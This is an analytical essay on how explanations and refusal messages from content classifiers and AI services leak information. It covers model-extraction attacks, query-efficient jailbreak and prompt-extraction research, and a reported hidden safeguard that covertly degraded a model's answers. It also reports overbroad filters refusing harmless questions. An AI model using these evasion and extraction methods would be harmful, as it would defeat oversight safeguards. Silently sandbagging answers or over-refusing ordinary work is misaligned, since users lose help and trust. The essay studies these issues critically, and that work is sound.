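Researchers had already been solving Wachter and colleagues' formula to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The best-known are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier assigns to an entirely different category. One method, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification. Wachter and colleagues describe adversarial examples as counterfactuals by another name, and they recommend using the same optimisation techniques to generate explanations.

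Wachter and colleagues saw two practical differences between attacks and explanations. Attack methods usually make tiny changes to many values, whereas advice to a person should change only a few. The altered photographs also seem to fall just outside the range of real images. A useful explanation has to describe something that could exist, so they doubted that their method was ready for images.

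Neither difference helps much with text, where changing a few words is normal and the result is an ordinary sentence. A more promising way to tell advice from attack is to ask whether the change alters what is true of the content or only how the classifier scores it. An applicant whose income rises from £30,000 to £45,000 is better able to repay a loan, whereas filling in the form in a way that the bank's model scores more highly doesn't improve an applicant's ability to repay.

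On the forum, the same edit can fall on either side, depending on who makes it.

| Post | Change | Under the forum's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Member's gift | Delete "on Saturday" | Permitted before and after |
| Dealer's listing | Delete "on Saturday" | Prohibited before and after |
| Dealer's listing | Give the item away | Prohibited before, permitted after |

The formula can't distinguish these cases because it includes the classifier's score and the distance but not whether the post breaks the rules. Wachter and colleagues state that such an explanation describes the model's classifications, which may not match reality.

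Searching for the smallest change makes this worse. Turning a sale into a gift means rewriting the listing, while deleting "on Saturday" removes only two words, so an exact calculation will always suggest the deletion if that reverses the decision. The advice leads to genuine compliance only when no superficial edit is smaller, which depends on how closely the learned rule follows the written policy. If the two matched perfectly, any change that reversed a decision would also fix the violation, and the advice would only show the dealer how to comply. But the mismatch that lets superficial edits work also causes the false positives for which people need advice.

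### How well the copying works on real data

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) reports the first experiments on copying a model from this kind of explanation. The targets were small neural networks trained on three public datasets to predict whether a person in census records earned more than $50,000 a year, whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years, and whether a Taiwanese credit card user would default. Each record contained 8 to 23 facts about a person.

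In the attack, the researchers submitted ordinary records, collected the decision and one suggested change for each, and trained a copy on both. They then measured fidelity, the share of fresh records on which the copy and the original agreed. The figures below assume that the attacker doesn't know the network's design and that the target doesn't use its training data to produce explanations. The last column is for a copy trained on decisions alone, with far more queries.

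| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89.0% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 89.1% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit default | 96.9% | 97.5% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

The experiments show that a few hundred explanations are enough to make a good copy of a small model, but they are a weaker guide to how many queries the explanations save. Copies trained on 100 explanations did better than copies trained on 8,000 decisions, but the copies trained on decisions alone were suspiciously poor. On the income data, that copy predicted people's real incomes correctly 76.1% of the time, and about 76% of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less. On the credit data it was right 77.9% of the time, and about 78% of those card users didn't default. A copy that gave the same answer to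 everyone would have scored about as well. Aïvodji and colleagues note that ordinary attacks work less well when one answer is much more common than the other, while suggested changes automatically supply an equal number of examples of each. That is a real advantage, but an attacker could get some of it without explanations by choosing queries more carefully, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

The copies' fidelity also depended on how realistic the queries were. With 1,000 queries on the income data, an attacker who knew only how common each individual attribute was could still reach about 93% fidelity. One who knew nothing about the data and submitted random combinations reached 84% to 86%. Fidelity rose when the service returned three, five or seven different suggestions per query instead of one, as expected from the toy filter.

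In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) found that this attack can misplace the boundary. A copy trained on a blocked post at (2, 2) and an allowed one at (1.52, 1.36) tends to put the boundary halfway between them, at 3a + 4b = 12. The copy would then allow a post that scores 11, which the filter would block. To fix this, they submit the suggested post as a new query and ask what would reverse that decision. Suppose the filter's suggestions go slightly past the boundary, and the first is (1.46, 1.28), with a score of 9.5. The second will be about as far past it on the other side, at (1.58, 1.44), with a score of 10.5. The true boundary runs through their midpoint, (1.52, 1.36), so a copy trained on this pair will tend to put its boundary in the right place. They proved that, for a linear model, one such pair yields a perfect copy.

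They tested the method on two artificial datasets and three small real ones: two sets of credit records, with 10 features each, and 506 Boston housing records. When queries were few, their copies agreed with the originals more often than copies made by earlier methods, averaged over 100 runs. The gap narrowed with more queries, because any method can train a good copy from enough decisions.

A forum that explains only its blocks would not answer the second question, because it allows the suggested post. But Wachter and colleagues recommended explaining favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, and proposed automated interfaces through which people could request these explanations. Following that advice in content moderation would provide everything needed for this attack.

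### Gradients and other measures of importance

Some explanations show how strongly each part of the input affected the score. The most direct is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. For the toy filter, the gradient is (3, 4) for every input. It reveals the weights in one reply but not the threshold, so the dealer would still need a short search to find the boundary. A smallest-change explanation based on straight-line distance reveals both the weights and the threshold.

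Gradients can reveal much more complicated models too. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Milli and others showed in 2019 that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can recover a simple neural network with h hidden units from a number of gradients proportional to h log h. With decisions alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of features. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 decisions. Each gradient contains one number for each of an image's 784 pixels, so 10 gradients provide 7,840 numbers, which helps explain the difference.

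For larger image models, the same researchers found savings of about a factor of ten. A later attack, MEGEX, copied a classifier of small colour photographs to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, where a comparable method without gradients took 20 million. Even so, 2.5 million queries would be hard to hide.

Few of these comparisons isolate the explanation's contribution, because the attacks with explanations often use better search strategies as well. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the right test compares the same attacker with and without the explanation, changing nothing else. In one image study they single out as close to this test, adding explanations to the decisions improved the copy's accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points on two easy sets of images, and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones. These gains seem much smaller than a hundredfold reduction in queries,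 though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

A forum that highlights the words that counted against a post gives a coarse version of this kind of explanation. How much it reveals depends on the detail. Oksuz and two co-authors had earlier built an attack that uses lists of important features to decide what to submit next. It closely copied a simple model of breast cancer records with 100 queries, but the same kind of explanation for individual pixels helped little in copying image classifiers. Withholding explanations doesn't remove the risk entirely, because an attacker can estimate which features matter by changing them and watching the decisions, though this takes more queries.

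### No one has measured it on moderated text

Of the 13 copying studies that Oksuz and colleagues compare, seven used tables of records, five used images, one used graphs and none used text. The records were mostly short rows of facts about people's finances, health or criminal history, and the models were tiny by current standards. The study closest to content moderation looked at cybersecurity classifiers, and smallest-change explanations again helped the copying.

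The absence is odd, because this kind of advice for text existed before Wachter and colleagues named it. They credit David Martens and Foster Provost, who in 2013 described a way to find the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as "adult". This method gives the publisher of a wrongly labelled health page a useful explanation, but it also gives the publisher of a pornographic page a list of words to delete.

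The most alarming theoretical result, that one reply can reveal a whole rule, does not carry over to a classifier like that. It requires features that can take any value and a reply that adjusts all of them at once. Advice about text names a few words, so it is more like the reply that lowers only b. The member who learns that the forum would have accepted the post without "on Saturday" knows that those two words raised the score from below 60 to 63 in that sentence. If the operator's search was exhaustive, the member also knows that no single-word change would have been enough. The member does not learn how the classifier treats the thousands of other words in its vocabulary, or the same two words in a different post.

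For someone who wants only to get that post through, how many queries an explanation saves depends on the kind of edit. The member's post has 18 words, so trying every deletion of one word or two neighbouring words would take at most 35 queries. A dealer with a listing of that length and fifty attempts could find the same edit without any explanation. But with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, there are about 414,000 ways to replace a single word in the post, too many to try. That figure is only an upper limit, because a person would skip nearly all of these as nonsense and might find a good one quickly. Still, it suggests that advice on what to write instead could save an evader far more work than advice on what to leave out.

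## Measuring leakage in bits per reply

Telling the dealer which words to delete may save a few dozen attempts, while suggesting what to write instead may save thousands. Information theory lets us compare such replies by counting the bits in each. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Entropy and the ceiling on a reply

The entropy of a reply measures how uncertain the user is about it beforehand. If the possible replies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ). *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) interprets entropy as the average number of questions someone using the best strategy needs to find the answer.

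When a classifier is equally likely to allow or block a message, its decision carries 1 bit. The dealer's halving search on the toy filter worked well because each midpoint made the two replies equally likely. Locating the crossing to within 0.01 required 7.6 bits, so it took eight queries. If the classifier blocks 99% of someone's drafts, a reply carries only 0.08 bits on average. Each block gives the evader 0.014 bits because it was nearly certain in advance, while the rare pass gives 6.6 bits.

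This is why trying words one at a time is so slow. There were about 414,000 ways to replace a single word in the member's 18-word post. If exactly one would pass and all are equally likely, finding it takes 18.7 bits. Nineteen bare replies could provide that much if each query could test half the remaining candidates, but each can test only one. The first reply therefore provides about 0.00005 bits, and the search takes some 207,000 attempts on average. A smallest-change explanation provides all 18.7 bits in one reply.

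An operator who chooses from a list of k possible replies can reveal at most log₂ k bits per reply. The entropy of the reply reaches that limit only if all k replies are equally likely.

| Reply | Possible replies | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or blocked | 2 | 1 |
| Allowed, or one of four reason codes | 5 | 2.3 |
| Allowed, or which word or two neighbouring words to delete from an 18-word post | 36 | 5.2 |
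| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Any selection of highlighted words in an 18-word post | 262,144 | 18 |
| Three word changes in a 2,000-word text, with a vocabulary of 30,000 | 3.6 × 10²² | 75 |
| Rationale of 16 words from the same vocabulary | 4.3 × 10⁷¹ | 238 |

Of the 75 bits in the three word changes, about 30 identify the words to change and 45 supply the replacements.

Real replies usually carry much less information than these ceilings allow. Most sequences of 16 words are nonsense, and a rationale that only paraphrases one of a few policies has few possible meanings. Many of the bits may also be useless to an evader, because the 75 bits concern one text and the next will probably need different changes. But a reply with a low ceiling can still be all an evader needs, because a bare "allowed" confirms that the text gets past the filter.

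### Mutual information and its blind spot

Entropy counts everything unpredictable in a reply, whether or not it has anything to do with what the user wants to find out. Mutual information counts only the relevant part. If T is the unknown fact and Z is the reply, the mutual information is

I(Z; T) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

where H(T) is the user's uncertainty about T before the reply and H(T | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

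Suppose the dealer knows that one of four words in a listing causes the block, and each is equally likely. H(T) is then 2 bits. How much the dealer learns depends on the query and the kind of reply.

| What happens | Information about the culprit |
|---|---|
| The forum gives the reason code "advertising", which is the same for all four words | 0 bits |
| The dealer deletes one of the words and gets a bare reply | 0.81 bits |
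| The dealer deletes two of the words and gets a bare reply | 1 bit |
| The forum highlights the culprit | 2 bits |

The reason code can leak more bits than the bare reply, but here it leaks nothing about the culprit. It could still reveal something else, such as which policy the forum applied. A reply therefore has a separate leakage figure for each thing someone might want to learn from it.

Because mutual information is an average, it can also hide a serious risk. Suppose that one of 1,024 possible edits would get a listing through. One forum reveals the right edit in a random eighth of cases and nothing otherwise, which leaks 1.25 bits on average. Another always narrows the list to 256 edits, which leaks 2 bits. A dealer with one attempt left would succeed 12.6% of the time on the first forum but 0.4% of the time on the second, even though the second leaks more bits. *Quantifying Information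 Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) gives a similar example, in which ranking two computer programs by mutual information gives the opposite order to most researchers' judgement.

An alternative, min-entropy leakage, measures how much a reply improves the chance of guessing correctly in one try. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives a theorem that the maximum min-entropy leakage also limits what an attacker with any other goal can gain. If an operator has a list of k replies, one reply can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most k, and N replies by at most kᴺ. With four reason codes and "allowed", the limit is a factor of 5 for one reply and 25 for two. After ten replies it is nearly ten million, so a short list of replies gives little protection from a persistent evader.

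Short replies can provide a stronger guarantee in some settings. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) proves that an analyst can keep asking new questions about the same data without getting misleading answers, if each answer contains few bits and is computed from a fresh random sample of the data. A classifier that judges a whole post by a fixed rule doesn't use random samples, so the proof doesn't cover it.

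### An experiment on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), used mutual information to study how much language models give away. They tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. Their simulated attackers tried to obtain an operator's hidden instructions, get content the model should refuse to produce, or recover text the researchers had made the model forget.

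The paper compared four levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the attacker saw only the model's answer. The other three added the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, its visible reasoning before the answer, or both.

The attacks took about a thousand queries when attackers saw only answers, about a hundred when they saw word probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning. These figures are rough, since the paper puts the reduction from full disclosure at about a factor of ten in one place and a factor of ten to a hundred in another. They are still the most useful result for an operator, because they come from counting attempts and don't depend on any theory of information.

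The researchers then tested whether the number of queries was inversely proportional to the information in each reply. They plotted the two quantities on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line for each model. Exact inverse proportion, where doubling the information halves the queries, gives a slope of −1. When the attackers adapted each query to the previous replies, the average slopes for the seven models lay between −1.03 and −0.97. When the attackers ignored the replies and only reworded their requests, the slopes lay between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information made little difference. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers lowered the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, again with a slope near −1.

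Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but their table includes one test, for DeepSeek-R1, with a p-value of 0.039, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. They ran many tests, so one such result could easily be chance.

The horizontal axis of those plots is harder to trust than the vertical one. Mutual information can't be measured directly from a set of replies, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to score how well the replies matched the outcomes of attempts. Three formulas, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, converted the scores into estimates that should on average be no higher than the true value. The researchers used the largest of the three and called it conservative. But an underestimate is risky for an operator, because an attacker may need fewer queries than predicted. Choosing the largest of three noisy estimates can also push the result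 above the true value.

McAllester (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, without assumptions about the data, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information can grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples. This limit matters little for a record of whether an attempt succeeded, which contains at most 1 bit, but it would matter for a hidden text containing hundreds of bits. Kaneko and Baldwin avoided the problem by measuring information about success, even when the attacker's goal was to recover a text, but their theory for that goal concerns information about the text itself.

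When the goal was content that the model should refuse, Kaneko and Baldwin used OpenAI's moderation classifier to judge success from the model's response. Anyone who can read that response can run the same check, so word probabilities can't add any information about whether the attempt succeeded. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that word probabilities or visible reasoning added about half a bit per query. If each success label belonged to the reply it was paired with, some of that increase must reflect how much information the neural network extracted rather than how much the reply contained.

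If the number of queries is exactly inversely proportional to the bits per reply, an extra half bit is consistent with a thirtyfold fall in queries only if each reply carried about 0.02 bits before.

None of these experiments tested a separate content classifier or its explanations. Word probabilities resemble a classifier's score and visible reasoning resembles a written rationale, so similar reductions are plausible, but the factors of ten and thirty may not apply to classifiers.

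### The claimed minimum number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin also claim to prove that no attacker can do better than a certain number of queries. Their theorem puts the minimum at

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the probability of error that the attacker will tolerate and I is the most information about T that any one query can provide. They state it for every kind of target T, including a yes-or-no question.

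A simple case contradicts the formula. Suppose the dealer wants to know whether the forum's filter blocks every post containing the word "Saturday", and considers yes and no equally likely. The dealer can find out by submitting one otherwise harmless post with that word. The reply carries 1 bit and leaves no chance of error, but the formula requires at least 7 queries for an error rate of 1% and at least 20 for one in a million.

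The mistake comes in the last step of the proof. The argument starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that Scarlett and Cevher (2019) survey in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. For a yes-or-no target, it shows that the replies must reduce the attacker's uncertainty from H(T) to at most h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. That gives

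N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I

Kaneko and Baldwin wrongly conclude that the replies must provide at least log₂(1/ε) bits. They correctly note that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), at least for small ε, but the attacker doesn't have to learn what remains uncertain, so an upper limit on it can't serve as a minimum for the information required. As the required certainty increases, the numerator in their formula grows without limit, while in the correct formula it approaches H(T), which is never more than 1 bit for a yes-or-no question.

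The theorem also fails when replies are unreliable. Suppose each reply to the dealer's question is right 90% of the time, with errors occurring independently across queries. Each reply then carries 0.53 bits, and the dealer's best strategy with a fixed number of replies is to choose the majority answer.

| Tolerated error | Replies needed | Minimum claimed by Kaneko and Baldwin | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
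|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| One in a million | 23 | 38 | 2 |

In every row, the dealer succeeds with fewer replies than the theorem allows. Fano's inequality gives a true minimum, but it isn't always useful because it doesn't account for how many repetitions it takes to become almost certain when any single reply could be wrong.

That number does grow with log(1/ε), so the theorem has the right shape for this example but the wrong scale. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) extends an older result by Marat Burnashev that keeps two costs apart. When there are M equally likely possibilities, the average number of queries needed is roughly at least

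log₂ M / C + log₂(1/ε) / C₁

for large M and small ε. C is the most information a query can provide about which possibility is true, and C₁ measures how sharply a query can distinguish between two possibilities. With replies that are right 90% of the time, C is 0.53 and C₁ is 2.54. As replies become more reliable, C₁ grows without limit and the cost of extra certainty disappears, as in the case where one post settled the matter. Kaneko and Baldwin's companion proof, that their minimum is achievable to within a constant factor, treats two quantities corresponding to C and C₁ as differing by at most a factor of two.

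Their reasoning is sounder when the target is one of many possibilities, such as a hidden text. For K equally likely texts, they use Fano's inequality to derive a minimum of ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I queries. With about a million possible texts and a 1% error rate, the attacker needs at least 18.8 / I queries. This exceeds log₂(1/ε) / I, so the simpler formula is true here, but it is a weak minimum because it omits the main factor, the size of the secret. For a yes-or-no target, K is 2 and the same derivation gives a minimum below zero. In their experiments, they also accepted recovered texts that were only similar to the original, which takes fewer bits than recovering an exact copy.

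The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings keeps the flawed step from the first preprint, and no correction seems to have followed. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, presents the bound as proven. *Spore* (2026) uses the formula. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) has a better version, which divides the entropy of the secret by the leakage per query and allows for the possibility that one query may be enough.

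The flaw doesn't invalidate the measured slopes. On a logarithmic plot, replacing log₂(1/ε) with another constant moves the predicted line up or down without changing its slope, so a slope of −1 fits the corrected formula just as well. But neither formula predicts that real attackers will follow the line, because both give only a minimum and attackers may take longer. The inverse relationship is an observation about these models and attacks. An operator shouldn't use the theorem to set a limit on attempts, because the margin of safety it implies may not exist.

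### What a count of bits leaves out

Even a correct bound depends on how much the evader already knows. Finding one edit among 414,000 takes 18.7 bits, but someone who knows how people usually phrase such posts might narrow the list to 50 and need only 5.6 bits. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) handles this for databases by assuming a limit on the adversary's prior knowledge. Operators rarely have a basis for choosing such a limit because they don't know who is reading their replies.

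Users can also share what they learn, so a budget that works for one person acting alone doesn't cover a group. The MBZUAI article suggests that operators calculate this budget as the bits per query times the number of queries allowed per hour, which gives an attacker's maximum rate of progress. A dealer limited to 50 queries at 0.08 bits each gets at most about 4 bits, but 20 dealers who share their results could get up to 80. The total will be lower if they repeat one another's queries, which they can avoid by dividing the queries among themselves.

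A reply can also leak information outside its text. If an operator sends suspicious posts to a slower second classifier, a delay may reveal that the first one flagged the post. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) inferred details of commercial AI systems from response times alone. According to the MBZUAI article, Kaneko and Baldwin's measurements don't cover such delays.

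For an operator choosing between explanations, the most important thing a count of bits leaves out is who benefits. Suppose the forum replies to each post with "allowed" or one of four reason codes. It could instead reply with "allowed" or one of four levels showing how far the post is above the threshold. Both replies reveal at most 2.3 bits. With a reason code, the member with the spare game learns which policy is at issue and has something to dispute in an appeal, while the dealer already knows that the listing is an advertisement. With a level, the member doesn't learn what was wrong, but the dealer can see whether each new draft is closer to passing.

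## What AI services tell users whose requests are blocked

In September 2025, when Anthropic's safety filters blocked developers' requests, the developers received no explanation. By November 2026, they received a reason code, usually with a sentence of explanation and advice to try another model. Between those dates, Anthropic released a safeguard that users couldn't see, and had to apologise for it.

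### From a bare block to a reason code

These replies go to developers, the companies and individuals whose software sends requests to Claude through Anthropic's application programming interface (API). Developers decide what to show their users.

In Anthropic's 2025 format, the reply contained whatever the model had already written, followed by a marker set to "refusal". Anthropic told developers that the reply included no other message, so they had to write their own for users. They also had to remove or change the blocked part of the conversation, or the refusals would continue. By October 2025, Anthropic was suggesting that developers who often got refusals from two newer models try an older one, Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions.

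Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the current format, which adds one of five categories and an explanation. In its example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."

| Category | What the request seems to seek | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks, such as writing malware | No |
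| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help developing AI models that compete with Anthropic's | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A copy of the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Anything else that the usage policy covers | No |

Some refusals fit none of these categories and come with neither a category nor an explanation. Counting "allowed", there are seven possible replies, so each can reveal at most about 2.8 bits of information, leaving aside the explanation. The explanation adds very little, because the example explanation only restates the category. Developers who use Claude through AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, get the same kind of reply. The sample explanation from AWS mentions Anthropic's usage policy but doesn't indicate what in the request violated it.

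Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any category except reasoning_extraction. Resending a request to the same model usually brings another refusal, so the company recommends trying a different Claude model. This works because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a weaker model may answer a request that a stronger one refuses. Developers can have Anthropic's servers switch models automatically, and the reply then names the model that answered and the category that caused the switch. Switching models gives honest developers another way to get an answer without revealing how to reword the request.

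Developers get that kind of help for reasoning_extraction, which has no recommended second model. Anthropic lists the usual causes, such as a prompt that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" section before it answers, and suggests permitted alternatives, such as asking for a short explanation. This is the closest Anthropic's guidance comes to a smallest-change explanation, but everyone gets the same published advice, whatever their request. For refusals in general, the only advice in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* is a comment in the sample code that suggests rephrasing or modifying the request.

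The charges in the table are meant to make large-scale evasion more expensive. Anthropic applies them to the categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Because misuse is rare, even a low volume of false positives can be a large share of blocked requests, and each one now costs an innocent developer money. At Claude Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words), a thousand blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost only $4. Charges at this rate would hardly deter someone trying fifty rewordings by hand, but they add up for someone sending millions of long requests.

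### Scores and severity levels from other providers

Other large providers have given developers more detail than this. Their replies in 2025 looked as follows.

| Service | What the developer received |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | A yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories |
| Google's Gemini API | A likelihood of harm in each category: negligible, low, medium or high |
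| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | A severity level in each of four categories: by default 0, 2, 4 or 6 for text |

Google's scale measures how likely content is to be harmful, while Microsoft's measures how severe the harm is. If a classifier is certain that a mild insult is harassment, the insult would rate high for likelihood but low for severity. A developer who blocks only high-likelihood content may therefore let through rare, severely harmful content that the classifier is unsure about.

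These services return more detail because they let developers decide more about what to block. OpenAI's endpoint is a free classifier that developers run on their own users' content, and they need its scores to choose a threshold. Google let developers choose the likelihood at which its filter blocked content, except in a few areas such as child safety, where it always blocked. Anthropic's filters enforce Anthropic's own policy and developers can't adjust them, so an honest developer would have little use for a score.

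In all these cases, end users see only what the developer passes on. A forum that used OpenAI's endpoint could reply "We did not publish your post" without showing the score. If it did show the score, its members would get the kind of information that let Tramèr and colleagues copy simple models with so few queries. Withholding scores from end users is a weak protection, because almost anyone can register as a developer.

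### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company reserves for vetted partners, but with more safety filters. Most of the new filters were visible to users. When one of these detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

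Anthropic disclosed a further safeguard on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests and protections. The company soon rewrote that page, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, had quoted the original. The safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines. It would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective by methods such as these:

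- altering the user's prompt before the model received it
- adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it works
- fine-tuning, or retraining, a small number of the model's parameters

The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the initial safeguard modified Claude's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Several news reports described the safeguard incorrectly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for example, said that requests quietly went to a lesser model. The difference matters to users because someone whose request goes to a weaker model still gets that model's best attempt, whereas a Fable 5 user could have received an answer that the company had deliberately made worse.

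Anthropic restricted this work out of concern that faster progress at other companies could produce equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that technical enforcement would also stop people willing to break the terms.

### How many people it affected

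Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of requests. The launch announcement reports fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, but that figure covers the visible filters. The two rates also can't be compared directly because a session can contain many requests.

The 0.03% figure also understates how often the safeguard affected the organisations that encountered it. Anthropic expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests, or more. They probably sent more than the average, which would lower the proportion, but an AI laboratory could still have received weakened responses every day.

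### The objections and the reversal

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of the criticism that followed within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, increasing the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, said that scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease might get worse help with the AI part of their work.

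Howard's and Neyshabur's complaints would apply even if the restriction were disclosed. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models, focused on the secrecy. In his Interconnects essay, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though he found them frustrating, and asked why it hadn't built one for AI research. He argued that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is itself misaligned. He also suspected that this safeguard existed mainly to protect Anthropic's lead, because the company treated this risk so differently from the others.

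Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports critics' worry that secrecy also causes a problem for research. A researcher who tests Fable 5 and gets a poor result can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard has suppressed it. A programmer whose harmless request the safeguard caught by mistake would face the same doubt. If the block is visible, the programmer can complain or use another model, but if it is hidden, they may trust a bad answer, and Anthropic never hears about the false positive.

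Late on 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they must be robust, which takes time. It said that hidden safeguards can have narrower targets, which allowed a quick release with very few false positives.

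A visible fallback gives an evader the usual signal of whether a request was allowed or blocked. Without the notice, the evader has to judge from the quality of the answer, which varies anyway, so each query reveals less. Anthropic did not explain why a hidden safeguard can be narrower. Presumably a visible filter has to catch both the original request and the rewordings people will try after seeing the notice, and a broader rule catches more innocent requests.

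If so, visibility also has a downside for honest users. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might experience more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The statement included no measurement of how much harder secrecy would have made evasion, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the hidden version would have been much more protective.

Anthropic's other filters suggest that a visible safeguard can withstand extensive probing if the company has time to prepare it. Before the launch, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for defeating the cybersecurity filters. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

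Under the revised policy, users of Claude's apps who ask for help with frontier model development get an answer from an Opus model and a notice naming that model. On the API, Anthropic by default blocks these requests and returns a reason. Anthropic dropped the 0.03% estimate from the revised system card, which now states only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. Lambert credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern but thought the change did not fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusal entirely.

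### "What is protein?"

The visible filters could also flag harmless questions. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

Blocking a schoolchild's question is plainly a false positive if the aim is to prevent biological weapons, but it may have been a correct decision under the deliberately broad rule that Anthropic had adopted in the meantime. Anthropic had stated at launch that Fable 5 would, for the time being, hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, because the company wanted to release the model quickly and could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones well enough. A better-trained classifier would block fewer harmless questions only if the company also narrowed the rule.

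Anthropic disabled the model in June after a US export-control order, and similar complaints appeared when it returned at the start of July. NDTV Profit (2026) reported screenshots in which Fable 5's safeguards had flagged questions about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, about mitochondria, and about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. At least one of these users got a basic answer about mitochondria along with the notice. Screenshots posted in anger show that such blocks happened but not how often.

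The July notice said that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work in coding, cybersecurity or biology, and that this allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos-level capabilities sooner. An earlier notice, which a user's complaint reproduced in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, was vaguer, saying that the safeguards had "flagged something in this session". Both notices told users that they might have done nothing wrong. But the July notice listed several fields, which is less informative than the single category that a developer receives, so a biology student reading it had to infer that biology was the problem.

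Even a precise category may not lead the user to the cause. Anthropic explains in its help pages that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A harmless question can therefore trigger a fallback because of a document the user never thought about. For the later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic adds that switching back after a fallback may trigger another if the original request is still in the conversation. It says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps, but does not tell the user which words to edit.

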